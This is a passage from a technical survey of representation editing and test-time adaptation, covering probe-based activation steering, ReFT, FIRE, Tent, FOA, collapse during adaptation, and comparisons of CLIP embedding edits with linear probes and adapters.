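with α = 0.5, so the activation moves by half its own length from the model's answer towards the probe's. If the two agree, nothing changes. The remaining layers then run as usual.

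Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 16.8 points on average. The table also shows how many wrong answers each edit corrected. One control replaces the direction with a random one of the same length, and another replaces the probe's answer with the true answer. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Corrected: probe's answer | Corrected: random direction | Corrected: true answer | Right answers kept |
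|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3 → 75.2 | 67 | 8 | 94 | 93 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3 → 69.3 | 65 | 7 | 88 | 79 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7 → 76.0 | 63 | 3 | 96 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 → 47.2 | 29 | 6 | 54 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0 → 41.5 | 31 | 5 | 94 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7 → 28.7 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 86 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7 → 90.7 | 38 | 4 | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0 → 89.7 | 52 | 18 | 100 | 94 |

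The random direction corrects far fewer errors, so merely disturbing the activation doesn't explain the gains. The control with the true answer corrects 94% of errors in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the weak point there is the probe, which often gives the wrong answer. In DeepSeek-Coder, the same control corrects only 18%, so changing this layer has little influence on the output even with a perfect probe.

The last column shows the drawback of the edit, which can spoil a correct answer when the probe is wrong about the question. In the most accurate model, the gain of 0.7 points is about three more correct answers in 400.

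### Does the detector transfer, and does the repair?

Ravulapalli and colleagues tested the detector under distribution shift by keeping its probe frozen while they changed the nouns and actions, the distracting prose or the amount of distraction. Across six models, the probe outperformed the model's own confidence by an average of 0.120 without a shift and 0.100 across the three single shifts, and it did better for every model under each single shift. With two shifts at once, the average difference fell to about 0.07. The probe still did better for five of the six models, but for OLMoE-1B-7B it did worse than the model's confidence, by 0.08 in one combination and 0.15 in the other.

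These figures measure the detector's lead over a baseline that may also get worse under shift, so they don't show that the detector's own accuracy held up. The result for new words is also hard to interpret, since a probe that chooses among a fixed set of actions has no label for a new action.

They did not test the repair under these shifts. Its class averages come from particular actions in a particular context, and the detector's results do not show that these averages would still move the model towards the right answer after a shift.

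They tested whether the repair carries over to other models when the layer and strength stay fixed instead of being tuned for each model. It corrected 25 to 59% of errors in four Pythia models, but at most 19% in four small models from other families. In those small models, even using the true answer as the target corrected only 13 to 38%. A better probe alone would not help them much, because the edit is in the wrong place.

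## Fitting small editors to unlabelled test data

Fog, blur and sensor noise are hard to describe to a text encoder. CLIP can embed the phrase "a foggy photo", but that gives a direction for the idea of fog, not for what fog does to the network's activations. The methods in this section learn the edit from the corrupted inputs themselves, without labels and as the inputs arrive, so they are forms of test-time adaptation. (LFA, the label-free variant of RoboShot, also trains on unlabelled images, but it passes through them many times and edits only the final embedding.)

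### An editor that rewrites a few directions

The editor comes from research on language models. *ReFT* (2024) leaves a model's weights frozen and inserts a small module that takes an activation h and returns

$$h + U^\top (Wh + b - Uh)$$

The rows of U are a few unit vectors at right angles to one another. The components of h along these vectors are given by Uh. The editor replaces these components with Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

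If the activation is h = (2, 1, 0) and the editor uses a single direction U = (1, 0, 0), then Uh = 2. If the target Wh + b is 0.5, the difference is −1.5, and adding it along U gives the edited activation (0.5, 1, 0). The target can be constant (W = 0, b = 0.5) or depend on the input. With W = (0, 0.5, 0) and b = 0, the result here is the same, but the editor sets the first coordinate to half the second.

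Several edits from earlier sections are special cases of this editor. Setting W and b to zero deletes the component along U, as a projection does. Setting W = U adds the same vector Uᵀb to every activation, as a steering vector does, and changes nothing if b is also zero.

*ReFT* trains U, W and b by gradient descent on labelled task examples. Its editors have 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA, a widely used method that trains low-rank additions to the weights. The paper claims the best results among parameter-efficient methods on three of its four groups of tasks, all except arithmetic.

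### FIRE's editors for video and sound

FIRE, from *Representation Editing for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation*, trains the same kind of editor without labels. The frozen model is CAV-MAE, which classifies video clips with sound. It has an audio encoder, a video encoder, a layer that fuses their outputs and a classifier. Unlike zero-shot CLIP, CAV-MAE has already learned the classes from labelled clips, so the editors only have to undo the corruption.

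The paper finds that the activations of clean and corrupted clips already differ in the shallow layers, and that the difference tends to grow with depth. FIRE therefore places an editor after every transformer layer of both encoders, usually with six directions per editor.

To enrich the available directions without adding parameters, FIRE mixes the directions in U with the real part of their Fourier transform before each use. The Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as the strengths of waves that add up to it. For example, the transform of (1, 0, 0, 0) is (1, 1, 1, 1). Adding the two and rescaling gives (0.76, 0.38, 0.38, 0.38), a direction that involves every coordinate. FIRE then makes the mixed directions orthogonal again. But in a space of 768 dimensions, the formula as printed makes the transformed part about twenty times as long as the original on average, so the mixture is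 nearly all Fourier transform.

The editors start with W equal to the mixed directions and b at zero, so the first batch gets the original model's predictions. FIRE then updates the editors on each batch to reduce the sum of three losses.

The first loss penalizes disagreement between audio and video. It works like CLIP's training objective, but pairs a video clip's frames with its sound instead of an image with its caption.

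The second compares the test batch with the source data, meaning the data the model originally learned from. For each encoder, with n layers, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} \Bigl( \lVert \mu_l^{\text{test}} - \mu_l^{\text{source}} \rVert + \lVert \sigma_l^{\text{test}} - \sigma_l^{\text{source}} \rVert \Bigr)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations in layer l. Somebody has to compute the source values before deployment and keep them.

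The third loss trains the editors so that the model makes the same prediction with 75% of the audio or 75% of the video hidden as it does from the complete clip. If the video statistics are further from their source values, the loss gives more weight to hiding the audio, which forces the video editors to make the damaged video usable.

### Results under corruption

The tests use Kinetics50-C, which has 50 classes of human action, and VGGSound-C, which has 309 classes of audio-visual event. Software corrupts the video in fifteen ways and the audio in six, and these tests use only the highest of five severity levels. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Tent and FOA, explained below, are adaptation methods designed for a single type of input.

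| Dataset and corrupted input | Unadapted | Tent | FOA | Best earlier method | FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics50-C, video | 60.5 | 60.1 | 62.7 | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| Kinetics50-C, audio | 69.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Kinetics50-C, both | 31.8 | 28.1 | 39.9 | 41.5 | 47.0 |
| VGGSound-C, video | 56.2 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 57.7 | 58.2 |
| VGGSound-C, audio | 25.0 | 4.6 | 28.9 | 36.5 | 36.9 |
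| VGGSound-C, both | 9.5 | 1.6 | 13.9 | 20.7 | 22.0 |

FIRE has the best average in every row, but its lead over the best earlier method is large only on Kinetics50-C. On VGGSound-C, the lead is 0.4 to 1.3 points. The gain over the unadapted model also varies by corruption. On Kinetics50-C, FIRE raises accuracy from 44.7% to 67.3% for foggy video, but only from 75.9% to 76.6% for changed brightness, which hardly hurt the unadapted model.

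Most of FIRE's improvement depends on the source statistics. With both inputs corrupted on Kinetics50-C, FIRE gains 15.2 points, and removing the second loss, which uses those statistics, reduces the gain by 10.4 points. Removing the prediction loss reduces it by 2.9 points, the Fourier step by 0.9 and the audio–video loss by 0.2. Across all six rows, the Fourier step adds between 0.2 and 1.1 points.

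Editing a single layer is much less effective than editing all of them. In the same test, a single editor gives 36.9% after the first layer and 36.5% after the last. Editors in the first half of the layers already reach 45.2%.

The paper emphasizes FIRE's small size. FIRE trains 68,000 parameters, compared with 169,000 for BriMPR, which trains prompts and is the best earlier method in five of the six rows. The 68,000 figure is for editors with two directions, which score 44.5% with both inputs corrupted. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of directions, so the six-direction editors in the table above have about 200,000, more than BriMPR and nearly as many as Tent. A small parameter count also doesn't mean that adaptation takes little compute, because each update needs predictions for the complete clip and two masked versions, and the gradient has to pass back through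 the frozen layers to reach the earliest editor. The paper gives no run times.

### Tent and the normalization layers

The usual point of comparison is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, designed for users who have a trained model and unlabelled test data but no source data. Tent trains the model to be more confident. Its loss is the average entropy of the predictions,

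$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is 0.69 for two classes at 50% each, 0.33 for 90% and 10%, and zero for certainty. Confident predictions are right more often, and corruption raises entropy, so lowering it can reverse some of the damage.

Tent changes only the normalization layers. Each layer standardizes an activation x to x̄ = (x − μ)/σ and outputs γx̄ + β. The scales γ and shifts β make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and Tent updates them by gradient descent on each test batch. In networks with batch normalization, where μ and σ normally come from the training data, Tent also recomputes them from the test batch.

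Recomputing μ and σ can reduce error more than the entropy training does. On CIFAR-100-C, a set of small corrupted images in 100 classes, the unadapted network's error is 67.2%. Recomputing μ and σ alone reduces it to 42.6%, and adding the entropy training reduces it to 37.3%. Transformers mostly use layer normalization, which already computes μ and σ separately for each input, so any improvement from Tent there has to come from the entropy training.

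Tent also failed in one of Wang and colleagues' own tests. When they tested a classifier trained on handwritten digits on photographs of house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### Shifting activations without gradients

FOA, the method of Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, suits devices that can run a model but not train it. One part of it is a plain edit. Before the classifier, FOA adds the same vector to the activation e of every image in a batch:

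$$e \leftarrow e + (\mu_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{test}})$$

FOA shifts the test activations so that their mean matches that of the source activations. TIE also shifts embeddings, but it needs a named attribute and a separate vector for each background. FOA needs only some clean images to estimate the source mean, and 32 unlabelled images were enough for ImageNet.

FOA also learns a prompt, a few extra vectors that it puts in front of the image patches. For each batch, it draws up to 28 candidate prompts at random, runs the model with each, and moves its search towards those with the best scores. The score combines entropy with the distance between test and source statistics, much like FIRE's second loss.

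Niu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, which applies the same fifteen corruptions to ImageNet photographs, using a vision transformer at the highest severity:

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds for 50,000 images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.5% | 119 | 819 MB |
| Shift alone | 59.1% | 120 | 821 MB |
| Tent | 59.6% | 259 | 5,165 MB |
| FOA, 2 candidates | 59.6% | 255 | 830 MB |
| FOA, 28 candidates | 66.3% | 3,386 | 832 MB |

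The shift adds almost no computation and achieves most of Tent's gain. The full method is far more accurate but takes 28 times as long as the unadapted model. When Niu and colleagues scored the prompts by entropy alone and left out the shift, accuracy fell to 44.9%, below that of the unadapted model. As with FIRE, much of the improvement comes from the source statistics.

### How adaptation collapses

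Tent's average of 59.6% includes a collapse on foggy images, where accuracy fell from 65.7% to 2.3%. The model had learned a shortcut for lowering entropy, which was to give every image the same label with high confidence. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes a second shortcut, inflating all the class scores so that the same ranking looks more certain. It also finds that collapse is more likely when the original model is weak. FIRE's comparison on corrupted audio is consistent with this, since Tent slightly improved the model that started at 69.4% and severely degraded the one that started at 25.0%.

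Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, explain how collapse develops in models like CLIP. Corruption makes the embeddings of different images more alike, so more of them end up closest to the same class embedding. Suppose every image in a batch ranks the same class first. A prediction's entropy is never less than −log of its highest probability, so the highest probability is at least e^(−H). Averaging over the batch gives

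$$\bar{p} \ge e^{-\bar{H}}$$

where p̄ is the average probability of the shared class and H̄ the average entropy. Once training has lowered H̄ to 0.1, that class has at least 90% of the total probability, and lowering the entropy further can only increase its share.

A model that still recognizes many classes doesn't rank the same one first for every image, so the result describes the end of the process better than its beginning. But Kang and Guo observed collapse on nearly all of the seven vision–language models they tested. Their remedy, CAMA, penalizes a batch when its average prediction differs from an estimate of the class frequencies. It prevented every collapse they saw, but it retrains normalization layers rather than editing representations.

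*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) finds that gradients often explode and then fade during collapse, which suggests that a few noisy inputs can start it. A common defence is to learn only from confident predictions, but *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of these are wrong, and later updates reinforce them. In its experiments adapting a ResNet-50 to ImageNet-C one image at a time, Tent reached 1.48% accuracy on fog, and recent methods collapsed there in up to two thirds of 100 runs, so a single successful run doesn't show that a method is stable.

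### Small batches and changing classes

A small batch also gives a poor estimate of the statistics that FIRE and FOA try to align. The error in a batch mean shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so for an activation with standard deviation 1 it is typically 0.25 with 16 inputs and 0.125 with 64. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) proves, for a simple model, that each batch size has a critical shift below which recentring the data adds more error than it removes, so the frozen model does better. FOA reduces the noise with a running average in which the newest batch counts for 10%. This is about as accurate as averaging 19 batches, if the batches are independent. However, the running average responds more slowly than a single batch mean when the corruption changes.

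Larger batches don't help if the classes arrive in order. When a batch contains only polar bears in fog, its mean differs from the source mean because of both the bears and the fog, and alignment shrinks both differences. In Niu and colleagues' test with images sorted by class, FOA's accuracy dropped from 66.3% to 62.1%, still well above the 55.5% without adaptation. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) found a smaller effect on a vision transformer compressed to 6-bit numbers. FOA scored 50.2% on shuffled images and 49.9% on nearly sorted ones, compared with 47.6% without adaptation. NEO, which only recentres the embeddings, dropped from 51.4% to 51.2%.

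Even methods that train on their own predictions can avoid collapse with small batches. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) limits how often each class is used as a training target. In a test on ImageNet-C where the same 50 classes dominated throughout five passes, none of nine runs collapsed. The error was 49.2% with batches of two images and 46.0% with batches of eight.

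FIRE was tested with batches of 16 clips on Kinetics50-C and 64 on VGGSound-C, and the paper doesn't vary the batch size or sort the clips by class. With a single clip, FIRE's audio–video loss is always zero, because there is no other clip to compare with. When a batch has many clips of one action, the loss pushes apart audio and video of that same action. FIRE has no separate entropy term, which removes the most direct route to collapse, and a model that treated all clips alike would fail to match the source data's spread. Both points suggest, but don't show, that FIRE is more stable than Tent.

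A collapse is hard to detect without labels, because a model that predicts few classes may be receiving inputs from only a few classes. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) resets the model when its predictions become too concentrated, and reports that even unnecessary resets can help by interrupting biased updates. FIRE's editors are easy to reset, because setting W equal to the current mixed directions and b to zero restores the original model exactly.

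### Is this still an alternative to fine-tuning?

Whether fitting a small editor counts as fine-tuning depends on whether the term means updating the weights, using labels or training at all. *ReFT* stands for "representation finetuning", although the paper contrasts its method with updating weights. Wang and colleagues use the term only for training on labelled target data, so ReFT's editors would count as fine-tuning but Tent would not.

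| Method | Pre-trained weights | Trained part | Task labels | Kept from source data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | Frozen | Editors | Yes | Nothing |
| FIRE | Frozen | Editors | No | Mean and spread in every layer |
| FOA | Frozen | Prompt | No | Mean and spread in every layer |
| FOA's shift alone | Frozen | None | No | One mean |
| Tent | Scales and shifts change | Scales and shifts | No | Nothing |

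Whether the weights stay frozen is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Suppose Tent changes a layer's scale from γ to γ′ and its shift from β to β′. Leaving the layer alone and passing its output y through an editor would give the same result:

$$\frac{\gamma'}{\gamma}\,(y - \beta) + \beta'$$

Tent under layer normalization is equivalent to a frozen model with an editor after each normalization layer, as long as no scale parameter γ is zero, and it can collapse in either form. Freezing the weights makes the change easy to undo and lets one copy of the model serve several users with different editors, but the loss still has to protect against collapse.

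FIRE is an edit in the sense used here and needs no task labels, but it does need gradient descent, access to every layer, a supply of test data and statistics saved from the source data. The last requirement can be a serious obstacle because developers may withhold source data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, as Wang and colleagues note. Users who can collect typical inputs may be able to use a small set of clean images instead, as FOA does with 32, at least for a model whose training data are easy to imitate.

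Niu and colleagues also measured how much freezing the weights can lower accuracy. Training a prompt on FOA's loss by gradient descent, without the activation shift, gave 64.6% on ImageNet-C, while training the normalization layers on the same loss gave 70.5%.

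## How edited models compare with fine-tuned ones

Many edits of CLIP's final embedding differ from a linear probe only in notation. The edit changes the image's vector and usually keeps the class embeddings, while the probe keeps the image's vector and learns new class weights.

### A linear edit is a linear classifier

Suppose an edit multiplies every image embedding x by the same matrix M. The score for a class with embedding c is then

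$$(Mx)^\top c = x^\top (M^\top c)$$

The right-hand side keeps the image embedding unchanged and replaces c with Mᵀc, so the edited model is a linear classifier on the original frozen embeddings. If the edit also adds a fixed vector t, as LEACE does, each class score gains a constant tᵀc, which acts as an intercept.

Rescaling doesn't change this. Dividing Mx by its length divides every class score by the same positive number, so the same class still wins. RoboShot, the method of Adila and colleagues, rescales the embedding after each subtraction, but its directions come from text and are the same for every image. With all directions scaled to length 1, its predictions are those of the matrix

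$$M = \prod_k \bigl(I + u_k u_k^\top\bigr)\,\prod_j \bigl(I - v_j v_j^\top\bigr)$$

where the vⱼ are the harmful directions and the uₖ the helpful ones.

In the earlier example, the image of a landbird over water was at (0.7, 0.3). Deleting the direction (0.9, 0.1) moved the image and gave a waterbird score of −0.1415. Changing the waterbird embedding from (0.4, −0.6) to (0.071, −0.637) gives the same score without moving the image.

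No linear edit of the final embedding can beat the best linear classifier on the same embeddings, whichever measure of accuracy is used. This limit applies to the plain and calibrated projections, RoboShot and its label-free variant, PRISM, LEACE and SPLINCE, as well as to linear probes and DFR.

We can infer little from the limit about how much a projection could achieve with the right direction. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two class embeddings. Removing one well-chosen direction can turn that difference vector by any angle below 90 degrees. The main difficulty is therefore finding the right direction without labels.

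The limit does not apply to edits that depend nonlinearly on the embedding. If waterbirds lay at both ends of an axis and landbirds in the middle, no linear classifier could separate them on that axis, but a small neural network, such as an adapter, could. DAT is nonlinear because it uses distances to stored images, and TIE is nonlinear because it applies a different threshold for each background.

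The limit also doesn't apply to edits inside the network, even when they are linear at the layer where they are made. FIRE's editors act before further nonlinear layers, and switching off an attention head in CLIP subtracts something that can't be computed from the final embedding alone. Avoiding the limit doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

### Edits and trained methods on the same datasets

Chuang and colleagues compare their calibrated projection with five methods that train on class labels. They copied the figures for the trained methods from Zhang and Ré. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets. It includes the zero-shot results from both papers, labelled by year:

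| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (2022) | 36.6 (92.2) | 74.0 (81.9) | 25.7 (87.3) | 62.1 (71.9) |
| Linear probe | 7.9 (93.5) | 11.9 (94.7) | 65.9 (97.6) | 28.3 (94.7) |
| Adapter | 60.8 (96.0) | 36.1 (94.2) | 78.4 (97.8) | 36.7 (94.2) |
| WiSE-FT | 49.8 (91.0) | 85.6 (88.6) | 65.9 (97.6) | 80.0 (87.4) |
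| DFR, subsampled | 63.9 (91.8) | 76.9 (92.5) | 51.9 (95.7) | 76.3 (92.1) |
| DFR, upsampled | 51.3 (92.4) | 89.6 (91.8) | 65.9 (96.1) | 83.7 (91.2) |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 (89.4) | 90.0 (90.7) | 86.9 (96.2) | 84.6 (90.4) |
| Zero-shot (2023) | 39.6 (77.3) | 75.9 (82.3) | 45.3 (84.4) | 72.8 (87.6) |
| Calibrated projection | 74.0 (78.7) | 82.2 (84.4) | 68.8 (84.5) | 76.1 (86.2) |

None of these methods trains CLIP's encoder. Even WiSE-FT, which normally averages the weights of two whole networks, here only combines a linear probe's outputs with the zero-shot predictions. The table therefore compares an edit with light training on frozen embeddings, and doesn't show how well full fine-tuning of CLIP would work.

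The calibrated projection has higher worst-group accuracy than the linear probe in all four columns. On Waterbirds it also beats WiSE-FT and both versions of DFR, but on CelebA it loses to WiSE-FT and to the upsampled version of DFR. The contrastive adapter beats the calibrated projection in all four columns, by 7.8 to 18.1 points.

Chuang and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, and describe their gaps as comparable to or smaller than the contrastive adapter's. The projection's gap is smaller only for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, at 4.7 points against the adapter's 5.7, and the adapter is still more accurate there, both on average and in the worst group. A small gap is a poor goal in itself, because a classifier that guesses at random has no gap.

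These figures may understate DFR's performance. Kirichenko and colleagues fit its last layer on data balanced by true group, but Zhang and Ré assumed the training images had no group labels. They guessed the groups by whether zero-shot CLIP classified each image correctly. One version of DFR then balances the guessed groups by discarding images, and the other by repeating images from the smaller group. The two versions differ by 7 to 14 points, so the results depend heavily on such details. All the trained methods did use true group labels in the validation data to choose hyperparameters.

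WiSE-FT with ResNet-50 beats both classifiers it combines. On Waterbirds, the zero-shot classifier reaches 36.6% and the linear probe 7.9%, while WiSE-FT reaches 49.8%. The two classifiers presumably fail on different groups, so each can correct some of the other's errors. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, WiSE-FT and the linear probe have identical results, which suggests that tuning gave the zero-shot classifier no weight.

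The table also roughly shows how much the linear limit matters. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, upsampled DFR, a linear classifier, comes within 0.4 points of the contrastive adapter. With ViT-L/14, PRISM reached 84.2% on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA, both within 3 points of the adapter, assuming the papers used the same CLIP weights. The best linear result in the table is well below the adapter only with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where the calibrated projection reached 74.0%. In the other three columns, a good linear classifier exists, but ordinary linear probe training doesn't produce it.

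### Why the linear probe fails on CelebA

The linear probe on CelebA has an average accuracy of 94.7% with both encoders, but its worst-group accuracy is 11.9% with one and 28.3% with the other. Zero-shot CLIP has far higher worst-group accuracy without any training on the task.

The cause is probably that there are so few blond men. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and a classifier could misclassify every blond man while losing less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

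Gender also helps predict hair color in these data. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men are, so the odds of blond hair are about fifteen times lower for a man. A probe that fits the training data well therefore lowers its score for "blond" when it detects a man, and it labels blond men as dark-haired unless their hair is unmistakably blond. Zero-shot CLIP never learned these frequencies. The calibrated projection instead makes the class embeddings less sensitive to gender.

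A probe can raise worst-group accuracy even when one group is rare in the training data. Waterbirds on land are just as scarce in their training set, but with ViT-L/14 the probe raised worst-group accuracy from 25.7% to 65.9%. With ResNet-50, the probe lowered worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 7.9%. ViT-L/14, the larger encoder, may separate the birds clearly enough that predictions rarely depend on the background.

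Probes do much better when the groups are balanced. Zhang and Ré also tested BREEDS Living-17, where each class combines several kinds of animal. The class "ape", for example, includes gorillas and gibbons. Each of these subclasses is a group, with 1,009 to 1,076 training images. The ViT-L/14 probe raised worst-group accuracy from 4.0% to 84.0%. Prompts that include the group information reached 48.0% without any training, so much of the zero-shot failure seems to come from class names that don't describe all of their members. A projection is a less obvious remedy here, because the differences between gorillas and gibbons aren't spurious attributes to delete.

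### How contrastive adapters use the labels

An ordinary adapter learns to move each image embedding towards the embedding of its class. Zhang and Ré noticed that the embeddings of same-class images from different groups could still be far apart, and that worst-group accuracy was lower when they were. Their contrastive adapter therefore also compares images with one another.

Training starts from the zero-shot predictions. Each "anchor" is an image that zero-shot CLIP gets wrong, such as a waterbird on land. Its "positives" are images of the same class that CLIP gets right, probably waterbirds on water for the most part. Its "negatives" are the nearest images of other classes, which are likely to include landbirds on land. For an anchor u with P positives p and a set of negatives m, the loss is

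$$-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \log \frac{\exp\bigl(\hat{f}(u)^\top \hat{f}(p)/\tau\bigr)}{\exp\bigl(\hat{f}(u)^\top \hat{f}(p)/\tau\bigr) + \sum_m \exp\bigl(\hat{f}(u)^\top \hat{f}(m)/\tau\bigr)}$$

where f̂ is the adapter's output scaled to length 1 and τ is a temperature. The loss falls when the waterbird on land moves closer to waterbirds on water and further from landbirds on land. A second loss keeps images close to their class embeddings. For this one, the misclassified images are repeated until they are as common in each batch as the correctly classified ones.

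The calibrated projection has a similar aim, but it works with pairs of written sentences, while the adapter learns from labelled images.

Comparing images helps most when the data contain a spurious correlation. On Living-17, where the groups are balanced, the ordinary adapter outperformed the contrastive one by 8.7 points with ResNet-50 and 2.7 with ViT-L/14.

Zhang and Ré also compared their adapters with methods that retrain every weight of a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. The best of these, Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA. The contrastive adapter for CLIP's ResNet-50 reached 83.7% and 90.0%, and the one for ViT-L/14 reached 86.9% and 84.6%. The adapters have about 263,000 and 198,000 trained parameters respectively, compared with 25.6 million for a full ResNet-50. Because the retrained networks were pre-trained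 differently, this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of CLIP's features from any accuracy lost by keeping them frozen.

The adapters' advantage grows when labels are scarce. With 100 training images from Waterbirds, only one of them from the smallest group, the contrastive adapter beat zero-shot classification by 20.8 points while SSA fell 17.6 points short of it. (These figures put the two methods 38.4 points apart, though the paper gives the difference as 42.6.)

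### Different starting points

The table has two zero-shot rows because the same encoder scored differently in the two papers. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré measured a worst-group accuracy of 25.7%, while Gandelsman and colleagues measured 47.7%. This 22-point difference is almost as large as the calibrated projection's gain with this encoder.

RoboShot's final accuracy of 45.2% almost matches Chuang and colleagues' unedited baseline, so ranking the methods by final accuracy would make RoboShot look useless. Ranking them by gain would unfairly favor RoboShot, because it started at 27.3% and had more errors to correct. On CelebA, the two zero-shot accuracies for ViT-L/14 differ by 10.7 points, more than three times the projection's gain there.

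Different prompts are one possible explanation. Adila and colleagues used "a landbird" and "a waterbird", while Chuang and colleagues used "This is a picture of a landbird" and the matching sentence for waterbirds. Wording can have effects this large. When Adila and colleagues added the background to the class prompts, as in "waterbird with land background", worst-group accuracy dropped from 27.3% to 10.4% with ViT-L/14 but rose from 27.9% to 43.5% with ViT-B/32. Zhang and Ré also tried prompts that name the background and gained 1.7 points with ViT-L/14 and 19.3 with ResNet-50.

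Naming the background changes a prompt far more than adding "This is a picture of", so these results don't settle whether the prompts explain all of the 18-point difference between the two papers or only some of it. Neither paper tests both pairs of prompts on the same weights. The weights could also differ, since Adila and colleagues loaded CLIP through open-clip, a library that offers several trained versions of the same architecture.

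A separate problem is that average accuracies on Waterbirds are not always plain averages over the test set. Zhang and Ré report an average of 93.5% for the ResNet-50 probe, which gets only 7.9% of its worst group right. The test set has 5,794 images, and its smallest groups are the two waterbird groups, with 642 images (11.1%) each, the size Adila and colleagues give for the worst group. Even if the probe's worst group is one of these, it must misclassify at least 591 images, so its plain average can't exceed 89.8%. Zhang and Ré must therefore have weighted the groups, presumably by their shares of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues did.

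Chuang and colleagues attribute the trained methods' higher average accuracy to training on the target dataset. If they weighted their own averages differently from those of the trained methods, part of the gap on Waterbirds comes from the difference in weighting. The weighting doesn't affect worst-group accuracy.

Comparisons with the linear probe are more reliable than most because a probe doesn't use class prompts. Its results would have been the same in either paper if the image encoders were the same. The projection beats the ViT-L/14 probe by 47.8 points on CelebA, which is too much to attribute to small differences in set-up. It beats the probe by 2.9 points on Waterbirds, but that means little because some of the dataset's species are mislabelled.

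### Training for domain and style shifts

It is harder to describe what an edit should remove when sketches replace photographs than when only the background or gender changes, because many things change at once. Methods for these broader shifts therefore often fine-tune the model on labeled data while trying to preserve what it learned in pretraining, as WiSE-FT does. A related method, "model soups", fine-tunes a model several times with different hyperparameters and averages the resulting weights.

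Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, applies the idea of model soups to adapters. Each adapter Aⱼ computes a correction to the image embedding x. The method averages the corrections of K adapters and adds the result to the original embedding:

$$a = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} A_j(x), \qquad f = \frac{x + r\,a}{\lVert x + r\,a \rVert}$$

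The residual ratio r controls how far the model moves from its original features. At r = 0, the model makes its zero-shot prediction. A good value of r is hard to choose without a large validation set, and Roschkowski reports that the averaged adapter is less sensitive to r than a single adapter.

Running K adapters would slow down prediction, but one can merge them exactly. Averaging two-layer networks gives another two-layer network whose hidden layer contains all the original hidden layers side by side. Eight adapters with 128 hidden units each, for instance, become one adapter with 1,024. (The output biases have to be averaged. The paper's formula places them side by side as well, which would give the wrong dimensions.)

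Roschkowski trains the adapters on 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class, with randomly chosen seeds, hidden sizes and learning rates. He measures robustness as mean accuracy over four variants of ImageNet, including ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A, a set of adversarial examples. The averaged adapter is reportedly more accurate and more robust to distribution shift than any individual adapter, even when their hyperparameters vary widely.

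Averaging should reduce errors caused by differences in the adapters' seeds or hyperparameters. It can't remove an error that all the adapters share, such as reliance on a background that predicts the class in every training sample. Even in a few-shot setting with two images per class, the method needs 2,000 labelled images to cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its advantage over single adapters is not evidence of how a label-free edit would perform on the same shifts.

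### Under shift, earlier layers can hold better features

The limit on linear edits applies to a particular embedding, and the final embedding may not be the best one. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at eight points in each transformer layer, such as the output of the attention block or the hidden activations of the MLP. They tested 15 vision models on 18 datasets. The models included DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, but not CLIP.

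The usual probe uses the output of the last layer. Probing the best location instead raised accuracy by up to about 10 points. In 64.8% of the 270 pairs of model and dataset, the best location was the MLP's hidden activations, just after the nonlinear function. Always probing these activations in the last layer was more accurate than the usual probe in 63.7% of pairs, but the gain was small, averaging between 0.4 and 2.3 points for the four models with 307 million parameters.

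The gains were larger on datasets where the usual probe was less accurate. For the 307-million-parameter DINOv2, the best location added 0.1 points on photographs of flowers, where the probe was already 99.6% accurate, and 8.4 points on the rough drawings of Quickdraw, where it was 59.6% accurate. Across datasets, the rank correlation between the gain and the probe's average error was 0.87. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a probe at 99.6% can gain at most 0.4 points. Odonnat and colleagues also chose the best location by its accuracy on the test data, which overstates the gain when there are many locations to choose from, and a model with 24 layers has 192.

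In a second experiment, closer to the problem that edits address, Odonnat and colleagues trained the probes on clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the best location for a probe moved to earlier layers and its advantage over the usual probe grew. The later layers may have discarded or distorted information that a classifier could have used.

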